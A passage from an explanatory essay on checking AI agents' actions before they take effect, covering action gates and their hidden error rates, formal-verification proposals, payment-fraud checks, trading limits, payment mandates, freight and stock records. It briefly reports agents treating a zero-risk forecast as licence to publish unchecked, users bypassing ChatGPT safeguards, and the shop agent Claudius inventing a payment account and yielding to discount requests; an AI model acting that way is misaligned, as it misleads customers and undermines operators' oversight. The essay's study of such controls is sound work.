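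In the third row's version, the gate still gave a verdict and could block risky actions, but the agent no longer received the explanation, the risk score, the relevant policy or the suggested actions. Completion fell by 10 points, presumably because an agent that gets neither a reason nor advice has trouble finding an acceptable alternative. If so, the missing content was useful, though more for finishing the task than for safety. This is a simpler explanation for part of the result than the one Zhao and colleagues give, which is that agents don't really use the content of predictions.

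The last row matters most for dry runs, because it shows that replacing a guess with an actual trial did not improve safety. The sandbox correctly shows what one action does, but each action is checked alone and only with the checks available. Suppose an agent is allowed to publish totals but not names. It reads the internal report, drafts a summary locally, and then publishes a draft that still contains names. The first two steps are harmless, and a trial of the first can't reveal that the third will break the rule.

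Forecasts don't fill this gap yet. When Zhao and colleagues asked models to predict risks several steps ahead, overall accuracy often held up, but many of the models caught far fewer of the risky steps. Accuracy can stay high despite this because most steps are harmless, so a model that never warns is usually right. Some agents also took a favourable forecast as permission to act. One treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish, and didn't check any further.

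### Blocked actions leave no outcome

A verifier that predicts badly could improve if it got feedback on its errors. For code, a failed test provides this within minutes. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how developers manage in other domains. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot.

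Of the 31 people who answered the survey's question on evaluation methods, 74% said that people evaluate the agent's output, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rules. They could choose several methods, so the 74% is the share who use human evaluation at all, although the paper's summary says they depend "primarily" on it. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test cases with known answers.

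One of those teams builds agents that help clinicians get insurers to approve treatments. Its agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. The team learns of mistakes only through their consequences, such as financial losses or longer waits for patients. If it takes three months to learn of a mistake and the team changes the agent every month, the version that made the mistake is no longer in use by then.

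Some outcomes never arrive, however long the operator waits. If a gate blocks a payment, nobody learns what the payment would have done. Consider two gates that each judge 10,000 actions:

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions admitted | 9,890 | 9,890 |
| Wrong actions admitted | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong actions blocked | 9 | 90 |
| Right actions blocked | 100 | 19 |

Both operators see 109 blocks and, if they are lucky, one error among the admitted actions, so their logs look the same. But Gate A catches 90% of the wrong actions and blocks five times as many right ones as Gate B, which catches 99% of the wrong actions. The gates differ only in the last two rows, which the operators can't see separately.

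Complaints alert the operator to only some kinds of false block. A customer whose refund the gate refused may write again, but a supplier whose offer the agent never accepted doesn't know there was anything to complain about. Training the verifier on its own records makes this worse. If a mistaken rule blocks every order from one town, the records will contain no successful orders from that town to show that the rule is wrong.

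An operator can get better figures in three ways. Experts can review a random sample of the blocked actions, though this gives their opinion rather than the actual outcome. The gate can record verdicts for a while without enforcing them, which shows the outcome of every action but lets the harmful ones through. Or the gate can allow a small random share of the actions it would have blocked. This last method is reasonable for refunds of 3,980 yen but unacceptable for a wire transfer of 50,000, so the verifier's error rate is hardest to measure for the actions where errors do the most harm.

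A random sample of the admitted actions also needs review. The insurance team and one other team have a model score its confidence in each response. They send the low-confidence responses to experts, along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that sample, they would never find the errors the model was confident about.

### Replacing the track record with a proof

If experience is slow, incomplete and soon out of date, one could try to prove in advance that an action is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this under the name "guaranteed safe AI". David Dalrymple wrote the paper, a position paper, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder whose Safeguarded AI programme took up the same approach. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

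- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings and how uncertain those effects are;
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where it can. For a single action $a$, the verifier might have to show that

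$$P_w(\text{unacceptable effect} \mid a) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

where $W$ is a set of world models that people consider possible and $\varepsilon$ is the risk they are willing to accept. Suppose an agent wants to send medicine in a van whose cooling lasts six hours. The drive normally takes three hours, and the world model cautiously allows traffic to double that. The van then arrives within six hours in every case the model contains, and the proof takes one line. If a bridge closes and the detour takes eight hours, the proof is still correct, but the medicine is warm.

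The strongest argument for the approach is that more testing doesn't remove some of testing's limits. Tests show how a system behaves in conditions like those tested, and an adversary will look for others. OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of how bridges carry loads helped bring failures below 0.4% per decade. A world model also makes assumptions visible. Anyone can read and question an assumption such as "traffic at most doubles the journey", which nobody could do if it were buried in a neural network.

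In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to build human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds, as it is to sell a drug without them. His example is a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm as a Python program, and a verification tool proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. But this result is about software, and arithmetic defines what "correct" means there.

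### What a proof covers

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification won't give strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon. His three main objections are that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world itself, that the most serious threats are too complicated to model, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the current state of the world precisely enough to use it.

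His example for the first objection is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. For the second, he considers a proof that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation. The developer can't know whether the reader will post the answer, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose minds the proof would have to model, and the same is true of an email that an agent sends.

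The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues accepts not only guarantees of zero failures but also an upper bound on the probability of harm, and sometimes an estimate of one, so Dickson is partly mistaken when he says that advocates mostly want the first. A reader also objected that Dickson makes the task harder than necessary. Dickson imagines testing whether a machine could make a dangerous virus by simulating a whole human body for years, but the machine could instead block the production of known pathogens. This narrower check is far easier, though it does not cover pathogens that nobody has listed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, agrees with Dickson about the broader question and says it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He does favour using AI to write verified software.

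Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote with Tegmark one of the papers that Dickson criticises, gives the most useful reply. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. An untrusted AI would submit a proof with each action or design, and a simple trusted program would check the proof. Omohundro's argument also weakens Young's theoretical objection, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are computationally intractable. Such results concern the hardest cases, which a designer can try to avoid.

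Another commenter, who likes formal verification, says that a programmer can prove that a program behaves as specified, but that it is much harder to prove the program will never harm another system. For example, it might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. The proof would have to cover everything that might go wrong in systems whose code the programmer has never seen. Harm outside software is even harder to rule out, because there is no code to read.

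Omohundro and others then debated whether known physics covers everyday life. He thinks it does. One critic replied that nobody has derived how water freezes from basic laws, and that engineers add safety margins to allow for effects they can't model. This debate hardly matters for refunds and emails, because even with a complete theory of particles, the shop couldn't predict whether a customer will send back money she received by mistake.

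Omohundro's advice is more useful when applied to something small, such as the daily spending cap described earlier. If an agent can pay only from one account, and the bank caps spending at 2,500 a day, the operator can guarantee that a day's mistakes cost at most 2,500 in payments. This requires a model of only one account and no assumptions about how suppliers, customers or markets respond. Engineers who overbuild a bridge similarly limit the effect of what they can't predict. The guarantee fails if the agent can spend money in another way, such as ordering on credit.

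## Payments and trading

A bank can enforce a spending cap because it keeps the account the cap applies to. Finance allows more such checks than most fields because amounts are numbers and somebody has usually recorded what is owed. A program can check whether an account holds enough money, whether a payment stays within a limit, and whether the company has already paid the same invoice. It can also compare the payee with a sanctions list, and the invoice with the order and the delivery receipt, but a payment to a thief can still pass all of these checks.

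### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose a company orders 400 crates at 120 each from a supplier it has used for years. The crates arrive, followed by an invoice for 48,000 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The company's agent proposes the payment, and the gate runs these checks:

| Check | What the result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and limit | The company has the money, and the agent may make a payment this large | Whether anyone should pay it |
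| Duplicates | The company hasn't paid this invoice number before | Whether it paid the same bill under another number |
| Order, receipt and invoice | The company ordered 400 crates, received 400 and owes 48,000 | Where to send the money |
| Sanctions list | The list doesn't name the payee | Who owns the payee |
| Check digits | The account number probably contains no typing error | Whose account it is |
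| Sender's email domain | The note came through the supplier's mail system | Who was using that system |
| Details on file | The account is new | Whether the change is genuine |

Some of these checks catch less than they appear to. US sanctions also cover companies at least half owned by sanctioned people, even if the sanctions list doesn't name them, so a gate needs ownership records as well as the list. To verify the check digits in an international bank account number (IBAN), a program moves the first four characters to the end, turns letters into numbers and divides by 97, and the remainder must be 1. This test rejects all but about 1 in 97 random numbers, but it accepts any real account number, including a thief's.

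The first six checks would pass if a thief had broken into the supplier's mailbox, copied the real invoice and changed only the account number. Even the strongest check in the table, the match between order, receipt and invoice, would pass because the debt is real. The seventh check only detects the change of account, which was already stated in the note. The company needs to know whether someone authorized by the supplier made that change. Nothing in the email can establish this, because anyone who wrote a false account number could also have written the rest of the email.

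The usual remedy is to phone the supplier on a number that the company recorded before the change. A thief would then have to control the supplier's phone as well as its mailbox. By the $p \times U$ rule, if a call costs 20 and the company could recover none of the 48,000, the call is worth making when more than one such change in 2,400 is fraudulent. These changes are also rare enough for calling to be practical. If 3% of a company's 2,000 suppliers change banks in a year, the company has to make 60 calls. A small test payment doesn't replace the call, because a thief who controls the mailbox can confirm by email that the payment arrived.

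The gate should apply to changes to the supplier file as well as to payments. If the agent can enter the new account number there, the next invoice will match the file, and even the seventh check won't flag it.

### What a name check adds

Banks can also check who holds the receiving account. In the UK, Confirmation of Payee has done this since 2020. The service compares the name the payer enters with the name on the account, and reports a match, a close match or no match before the payer commits. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check free of charge since October 2025. Business customers can opt out when they submit many payments as one package, which is how companies often pay suppliers. In the US, the law generally lets the receiving bank rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different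 people.

Checking that the payee's name matches the account catches many typing errors, as well as thieves who use an account in an unrelated name. It doesn't protect a payer who believes the thief's story. For example, a fake note from the supplier might say that it now collects its bills through a finance company called Harbour Trade Finance. The agent enters that name, and the bank correctly reports a match because Harbour Trade Finance holds the account, but the supplier has never heard of the company. A thief could also register a company whose name closely resembles the supplier's.

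Even a "no match" result stops a payment only if the payer takes it seriously, and a thief can tell the payer in advance that the bank's records are out of date. An agent's operator can guard against this by programming the gate to abstain on every result except a match, whatever explanation an email gives.

Losses have continued despite name checks. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, put losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which victims make the payment themselves, at about £450 million in 2024. Many of those cases were scams such as selling goods that didn't exist, and the seller's account name may well have been correct. That year the FBI recorded 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, the category that covers the crate invoice, with reported losses of $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 each. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and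 very small firms for most domestic authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 a claim. Larger companies usually bear the loss themselves.

### Limits before a trade

A trading program may send thousands of orders a second to a stock exchange, too many to confirm each one by phone, so brokers rely on limits instead. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, requires a broker with access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. The broker's system must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders whose price or size is out of range and orders that look like duplicates.

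These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer that trades at high speed might prefer to check its own orders to save time, but the rule generally doesn't let the broker rely on those checks. A verifier needs the same independence from the agent it checks. The rule leaves the broker to set the limits and connect them to the orders.

Knight Capital, a large US broker, had a limit that it had never connected. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight installed new code in the summer of 2012 on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. When trading began on 1 August, orders meant for the new code reached the eighth server and activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function kept sending orders to the exchanges because a later change had disconnected the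 part that detected when a customer's order was complete.

While handling 212 customer orders, the server produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The trades covered over 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a check on the size of each order would have passed nearly all of them. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares accumulated, but no program enforced it. According to the SEC, Knight also lacked a control at the last point before orders left for the market, such as one that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. That comparison would have shown millions of orders going out for the 212 that had come in, without requiring any judgment about the stocks.

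Citigroup had working controls in London on 2 May 2022, but they stopped only part of a mistaken order. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority reported in 2024 that a trader had meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He entered the figure in the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

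A pop-up containing 711 alerts had warned the trader. He could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and could dismiss the pop-up without reading the rest. The FCA criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. The basket was more than 7,000 times as large as he intended, so even a very generous limit on the total would have stopped it. The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

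A broker could have prevented most of the damage in both cases by enforcing limits, without knowing whether the trades were sensible. Limits are therefore a good first defence for an agent that trades, if they apply to the total as well as to each order, are enforced at the last step, and can't be dismissed with a click. But an agent could still lose a lot of money on bad trades that stay within every limit.

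### A trading agent and its operator

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on how to divide that work. It describes a trading agent that began running in August 2026. The agent uses a paper account, where orders fill at market prices but no real money is at stake. The paper's first author is the agent's only supervisor.

Each of the agent's strategies is a file containing a thesis, such as why to hold shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and rules, such as "sell everything if the price falls below 170". During trading hours, ordinary code compares the rules with current prices and either places an order or queues one for the operator, depending on the rule. Each night, a Claude model reviews the day and can propose changes to the thesis and the rules, but it has no tool for placing orders.

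Code handles the checks that require only arithmetic or file comparison. It caps the value of each order, the number of trades a day and the money at risk in options. The value caps don't apply to orders that close an option position, since blocking one could trap the operator in a loss. When the agent proposes a change to a strategy, code checks byte for byte that nobody has altered the file in the meantime. It also rejects any proposal that would change who must approve orders or whether the strategy is active. The agent can therefore tighten a stop-loss rule, which sells shares once they fall to a set price, but it can't give itself more authority.

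For the first two and a half weeks, the operator judged whether each change from the nightly review was wise before it took effect. He approved four and rejected two. For the next five weeks, such changes took effect as soon as they passed the code's checks. The system applied 56 of them, and the checks rejected none. The operator could still change strategies through a chat, and he later used it to remove 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added on its own. Half of those removals came at least eight days after the rule took effect.

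Zhang concludes that each layer caught a different kind of failure, but the results support a weaker claim. In both rejected proposals, the agent wanted to buy after prices had risen, while the operator believed that chip shares move in cycles and would fall again. Nobody established who was right, and the paper doesn't report returns. The rejections therefore show only that the agent and the operator disagreed. Zhang acknowledges that the same is true of the 11 removed rules. The code's checks retired three outdated drafts but never rejected a change, so we can't tell how reliably they would stop a bad one. An emergency switch that returns decisions to the operator after large losses also never triggered.

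The operator himself discovered two silent failures, neither of which involved a bad decision by the agent. In one, four strategies were in draft status for several days, so no program was watching their stop-loss rules, but every screen displayed the strategies as normal. In the other, the broker's system reported success but returned no order number, and AllPath recorded trades that had never happened and used up five rules that could fire only once. The repairs were simple: a "not monitored" label on inactive strategies, and a rule that treats a reply without an order number as an error.

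The nightly review also found a faulty limit. One strategy capped a position with the condition "weight < 12", meaning 12%, but the system stored 12% as 0.12. The limit existed and the program evaluated it correctly, but no position could reach 12, so it could never block anything. This is a third way for a limit to fail, besides Knight's and Citigroup's. An operator can look for such faults by sending the gate an order that it should refuse.

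Human approval also took time, with a median of 8.8 hours across the six decisions and 80.7 hours for one that spanned a weekend. AllPath's approval screen for orders therefore shows the current price next to the price that triggered the order, to help keep the operator from approving a trade that no longer makes sense.

### Writing down what the buyer asked for

The operator of AllPath could correct the agent because he knew what he wanted. A bank or shop that receives an order from a customer's agent doesn't know what the customer wanted, so payment companies have begun to record the customer's instructions before the agent spends anything. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open specification for such records. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, is now developing it further.

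AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the records "mandates". A customer who won't be present for the purchase uses them as follows:

1. She tells the agent what she wants, and the agent drafts a set of constraints on the cart and on the payment.
2. A "trusted surface", which must not run on a language model, displays the draft. She approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and this produces signed open mandates.
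3. The agent later fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this cart. They contain a hash, a short code computed from the signed cart, which would no longer match if anyone altered the cart.
5. The merchant checks the cart against her constraints. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment.
6. Signed receipts record the result and can serve as evidence in a dispute.

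If she is present at the end, she approves the final cart herself and the open mandates are unnecessary.

The constraints are precise enough for ordinary code. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, those on the payment can limit the payee, the amount, the total budget and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a constraint on the cart as a list of requirements, each with acceptable products and a quantity. Let requirement $i$ call for $q_i$ items, let the cart contain $n_j$ of product $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be how many of product $j$ count towards requirement $i$, which is zero unless the product is acceptable. The cart passes if some choice of whole numbers $x_{ij}$ gives

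$$\sum_j x_{ij} = q_i \ \text{for every } i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i x_{ij} = n_j \ \text{for every } j$$

The first condition means the cart meets every requirement, and the second means it contains nothing extra. If she wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, a cart with red shoes and socks passes, but a cart with red shoes and blue shoes fails because the second pair can't count as socks.

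American Express, which issues the card, does more of the checking itself. Its *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions with Amex Agentic Commerce Experiences* (2026) describes a design that stores the customer's instructions as a "structured contract". The contract can specify what to buy, where, for how much, and when the agent needs further approval. Before the agent can pay, American Express checks that the contract is still valid and that its constraints are met. It then issues a temporary substitute for the card number, restricted to that contract.

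American Express published its full framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. According to etailment's *American Express* (2026), the framework can record conditional purchases, such as travel insurance that the agent may buy only after booking the flights. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that no live system uses the framework yet.

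| | AP2 | American Express |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer approves | The final cart, or constraints on the cart and payment | The captured instructions, such as merchant and budget |
| Who checks the goods | The merchant | American Express, if it receives details of the cart |
| Who checks the payment | The supplier of the card details, the payment processor and sometimes the card network | American Express, before it issues the substitute number |
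| If the agent makes a mistake | Signed records serve as evidence, and others decide who pays | A promise of future cover for eligible US cardholders |

A weak point of AP2 is that the merchant, who profits from the sale, decides whether the cart fits the customer's constraints. A merchant that ignored them would take a risk, though, because the signed mandate would be evidence against it. AP2 also forbids an agent to use an open mandate for a second purchase while the first is pending. The specification makes the agent responsible for following this rule, even though it treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the other parties would be wise to track purchases under the mandate themselves.

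A card issuer such as American Express sees the merchant and the amount of an ordinary payment, but not what is in the cart. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) relays an example from Hannah Bozian, a vice president at American Express. A customer asks for white Nike shoes in size 9, the agent orders from Adidas, and the framework blocks the purchase. A substitute card number that works only at Nike would be enough to block that order. To catch an agent that ordered size 6 from Nike, American Express would need to see the contents of the cart. American Express's *The next generation of commerce* lists a service for this, called Cart Context, whose specification was still under development in the spring of 2026.

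A company can also give the agent less to decide. *What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026), by the UK payments company GoCardless, describes a live charity donation made through a chat agent. The system fixes the amount before the conversation starts. The payer enters her bank details in a secure form that the agent can't read, and the agent learns from GoCardless's systems whether the payment was set up. An agent built this way can still give bad advice, but it can't change the amount or invent a successful payment. The approach suits a donation with a few set options better than shopping for shoes.

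### A purchase within the limits that nobody wanted

These records can prove that a purchase meets the conditions the customer signed, but not that she wanted it. As with the refund for the cracked kettle, an action can satisfy every recorded condition and still be wrong.

Suppose she asks for a laptop charger. The agent finds one for 40 and drafts a mandate to buy it from either of two shops for no more than 60. She recognises the word "charger", sees a reasonable price and signs, but the charger has the wrong plug. The hash still matches, and the merchant and the card company both confirm that the agent bought exactly what she approved.

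The agent made the mistake before the first signature, when it decided what she needed. AP2 doesn't cover that step. It requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and an unsure merchant can ask the customer to confirm. These measures help if she can spot the error in the description, but less so if she doesn't know which plug her laptop takes or has approved so many drafts that she no longer reads them.

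Adding constraints stops more unwanted purchases, but it also blocks some that the user would have liked. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. The budget is easy to record, but AP2 defines no constraint for "close to the main stage", so the agent might translate it into a list of acceptable seats. If the list covers only the first five rows, the user may miss good seats in the sixth, but if it covers the first thirty, she may get seats she considers far away. Developers can define new kinds of constraint in AP2, but each needs a procedure that a program can follow, and somebody still has to decide what counts as close.

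American Express's announced terms for its planned protection reflect this limit. The company would cover purchases that deviate from the instructions the customer approved, usually after she has tried to return the goods. It warns that claims may fail if her intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. This restriction is understandable, since otherwise anyone could claim a refund by calling a purchase disappointing, but it makes the protection weakest for requests that leave the agent the most to interpret.

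### Who bears the loss

US law often treats a purchase by an AI agent as authorised even if the customer didn't want it, so her bank may not have to refund it. According to an alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, the law is largely settled for disputes between a customer and her bank, but not for those between a customer and the company that provides the agent.

Regulation E contains the main rules for transfers from a consumer's bank account. If a consumer gives someone the means to make transfers, that person's transfers generally count as authorised, even if they go beyond what the consumer allowed. The official commentary uses the example of a family member or co-worker. The consumer is liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The reasoning is that the bank can see that she gave the person access but can't see what she told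 them. The regulation refers to a "person", so a court would have to decide how it applies to software, presumably by looking to the company that runs the agent. The alert applies the same principle to humans and AI, but cites no court decision about an AI agent.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority depends on what others can reasonably conclude from the cardholder's actions. If she registers her card with a shopping agent, a shop can reasonably assume that the agent may buy shoes, even if she privately told it to buy only socks. A purchase that exceeds her instructions may therefore count as authorised. She can still dispute a purchase because she didn't accept the goods or because the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed. The merchant then usually bears the loss, even if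 it followed the agent's order exactly.

Disputes with the agent's provider depend on what the customer said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In the alert's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the customer's stated limits but leaves her only one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She never asked for enough time to make the connection, but she could argue that this was obvious. Even if a signed mandate settled what she had stated, a court would still have to decide what her instructions implied.

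The records are more useful for finding out what kind of failure occurred. Wagner and Mushahwar, two lawyers who advise on payments, point out that a disputed purchase might come from a customer's agent that misunderstood her, an agent a criminal had hijacked, or a criminal's agent posing as hers. These cases can look alike at first but may have very different legal outcomes. A mandate signed by both the customer and her agent would help rule out an impostor, though a hijacked agent could still do anything a valid mandate allows.

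Businesses have less protection than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in substantially the same form, governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a signed instruction from a particular system. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss, even if nobody at the company authorised the payment. In the crate invoice case, the company's own agent sent the order through the agreed procedure, so the bank has no duty to refund the 48,000. The bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but the thief has often withdrawn it by then. The company also still owes its supplier for the crates.

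## Freight, stock and other physical operations

A bank balance is itself a record, so a program can read exactly how much is in the account. The record of a box, however, can be wrong about what the box contains. Some checks on a shipment are still as exact as checks on a payment, but others depend on facts that no program in the office can read.

### A load of vaccines

Suppose an agent at a US medical wholesaler wants to send two hospitals 12 pallets of vaccine that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. The truck would leave at 06:00, drive six and a half hours to the first hospital, unload for an hour, then drive two and a half hours to the second. The gate can pass this plan to a solver, a program that tests a plan against numerical constraints or searches for one that meets them all.

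| Check | The plan | The limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pallets | 12 | 16 |
| Weight | 4,800 kg | 7,000 kg |
| Arrival at the first hospital | 12:30 | 12:00 to 14:00 |
| Arrival at the second hospital | 16:00 | 15:00 to 17:00 |
| Driving time, including an hour the driver has already driven | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| Driver's licence | Expires next year | Valid today |

For the arrival times, let $a_i$ be the arrival at stop $i$, $s_i$ the unloading time there and $t_i$ the drive to the next stop. If the delivery window at stop $i$ runs from $e_i$ to $l_i$, the solver requires

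$$a_{i+1} = a_i + s_i + t_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad e_i \le a_i \le l_i$$

Once somebody has supplied the numbers, a solver needs no human judgement. It can also do tasks that human dispatchers find hard, such as fitting 300 deliveries onto 40 trucks without breaking any limit.

But the solver treats a drive of six and a half hours as a fact, when it is a forecast. If a traffic jam adds 70 minutes to the first leg, the truck still reaches the first hospital in time, at 13:40. It would then reach the second at 17:10, after the dock closes, and the driver would pass the 11-hour limit ten minutes before getting there. (US rules allow up to two extra hours for road conditions that nobody could have foreseen, so someone would also have to decide whether this jam counts.)

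Other assumptions don't appear in the plan. Scanning a pallet's barcode confirms its label but not what is in the vials. A sensor in the trailer measures the current air temperature, so it can't show that the pallet stood on a warm dock yesterday. Some vaccines permanently lose potency if they freeze even once, and a thawed vial can look normal. Many vials carry a label that darkens with accumulated heat, but it doesn't detect freezing. To know the temperature history, the wholesaler needs a recorder that has travelled inside the box since the factory. The wholesaler also needs someone at the hospital to move the pallets into a fridge when they arrive.

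A plan can therefore be feasible on paper and still have a substantial chance of failing. If it depends on ten independent assumptions and each holds 95% of the time, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. The operator can give the solver cautious estimates, such as a travel time that only one journey in twenty exceeds, but the gate will then block some deliveries that would have arrived safely. If a hospital needs vaccines today, wrongly blocking the delivery may do as much harm as delivering them late.

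### Boxes marked "empty"

The worst case is a shipment whose papers pass every check but misdescribe the cargo. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire soon after leaving Miami for Atlanta and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), attributes the fire to oxygen generators in the cargo compartment. These canisters produce oxygen for passengers' masks through a chemical reaction that also gives off a lot of heat.

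SabreTech, a repair contractor, had removed the generators from other ValuJet planes because they had passed their expiry date. Nobody had fired them, though most people would call an expired canister "used up". The Los Angeles Times' *Screams of ‘Fire!’ Filled ValuJet Cabin Before Crash* reports a SabreTech official's testimony that someone wrongly tagged the canisters as repairable. A stock clerk took the tag to mean that somebody had already activated them, and told a shipping clerk to label them "empty". Many of the 144 canisters were still full of reactive chemicals.

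According to *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*, an accident summary by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the canisters travelled without their safety caps in five boxes. The shipping ticket listed them as "Oxy Canisters - Empty". AVweb's *Close-Up* recounts that the crew's loading form put the plane's cargo at 4,109 pounds and that the ramp agent showed the first officer the ticket before loading. The ramp agent said they did not discuss the canisters.

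A program that checked the weight and the ticket would probably have approved this load too. But the ticket, though false, gave a reason to question the load. The FAA notes that even spent generators count as hazardous waste because of the residue inside them, and ValuJet had no authority to carry hazardous materials. A verifier given both facts could have responded to the word "oxy" by withholding approval until somebody opened a box.

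It could also have looked for the events that would have made the declaration true. A generator becomes empty only when somebody fires it, so the workshop's records should have had 144 entries for firing the 144 empty generators. Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592* quotes the NTSB's conclusion that SabreTech's shipping department had no formal system for tracking hazardous materials.

The plane's physical protection depended on a similar assumption. The compartment was designed to limit the air supply so that a fire would run out of oxygen. That works for burning suitcases, but not for oxygen generators, which supply their own.

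### How a wrong count becomes a wrong order

Errors in stock records are less dramatic but far more common. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% did not match the physical stock, counting differences of even a single item. About a fifth of the records were off by six items or more.

Most of the variation in the accuracy of stock records was between individual products. Differences between product categories explained 26.4% of it, and differences between stores explained only 2.7%, so distrusting the worst stores would do little to solve the problem. An agent would have to decide which records to trust product by product, even among similar items such as different kettles.

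Suppose an agent follows a sensible reorder rule and, when the stock record falls to 10 kettles or fewer, orders enough to bring it up to 40. The record shows 20 kettles, but 12 of them are missing because of theft and a miscounted delivery. The shop sells the 8 it really has, and the record falls to 12. The shop has none left to sell, so the record stays at 12 and the agent never reorders.

More generally, let $x$ be the true stock, $r$ the recorded stock and $e = r - x$ the error. Each sale lowers $r$ and $x$ by one, so $e$ doesn't change. The record stops falling when $x = 0$, at which point $r = e$. With a reorder point of $s$, the agent therefore orders only if

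$$e \le s$$

With $s = 10$ and $e = 12$, the shop stays out of kettles until someone checks the shelf. If the error runs the other way, and the record shows 5 kettles when the shelf holds 30, the agent buys 35 more that the shop doesn't need. In both cases the agent follows the rule correctly, and a verifier that reads the same record won't detect the error.

Sales figures provide some independent evidence. If a shop sells an average of four kettles a day, at random times, the chance of selling none for two days is about 0.03%. After two days without a sale, a program could ask a member of staff to look at the shelf. For a product that sells once a week on average, the chance of no sales in two weeks is 14%, so the same check would take much longer to provide useful evidence.

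The alternative is to count the stock. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy in Grocery Retailing* (Rekik, 2026) reports a field quasi-experiment, without random assignment of stores, in which auditing a store's stock raised its sales by 11%. All of the gain came from products whose records were too high, as expected from the frozen reorder rule. A shop that plans to let an agent order stock would probably benefit from paying for a count first.

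### Shops run by agents

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge and some baskets, and Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the inventory held about 30 of each product and the agent should not order far more than that. Nothing suggests that software enforced this limit.

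The shop lost money in its first phase, in 2025, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reports that after an employee asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost without doing any research. For a while, it also told customers to send money to a payment account it had invented. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes. It announced that it would abolish the codes but was offering them again within days.

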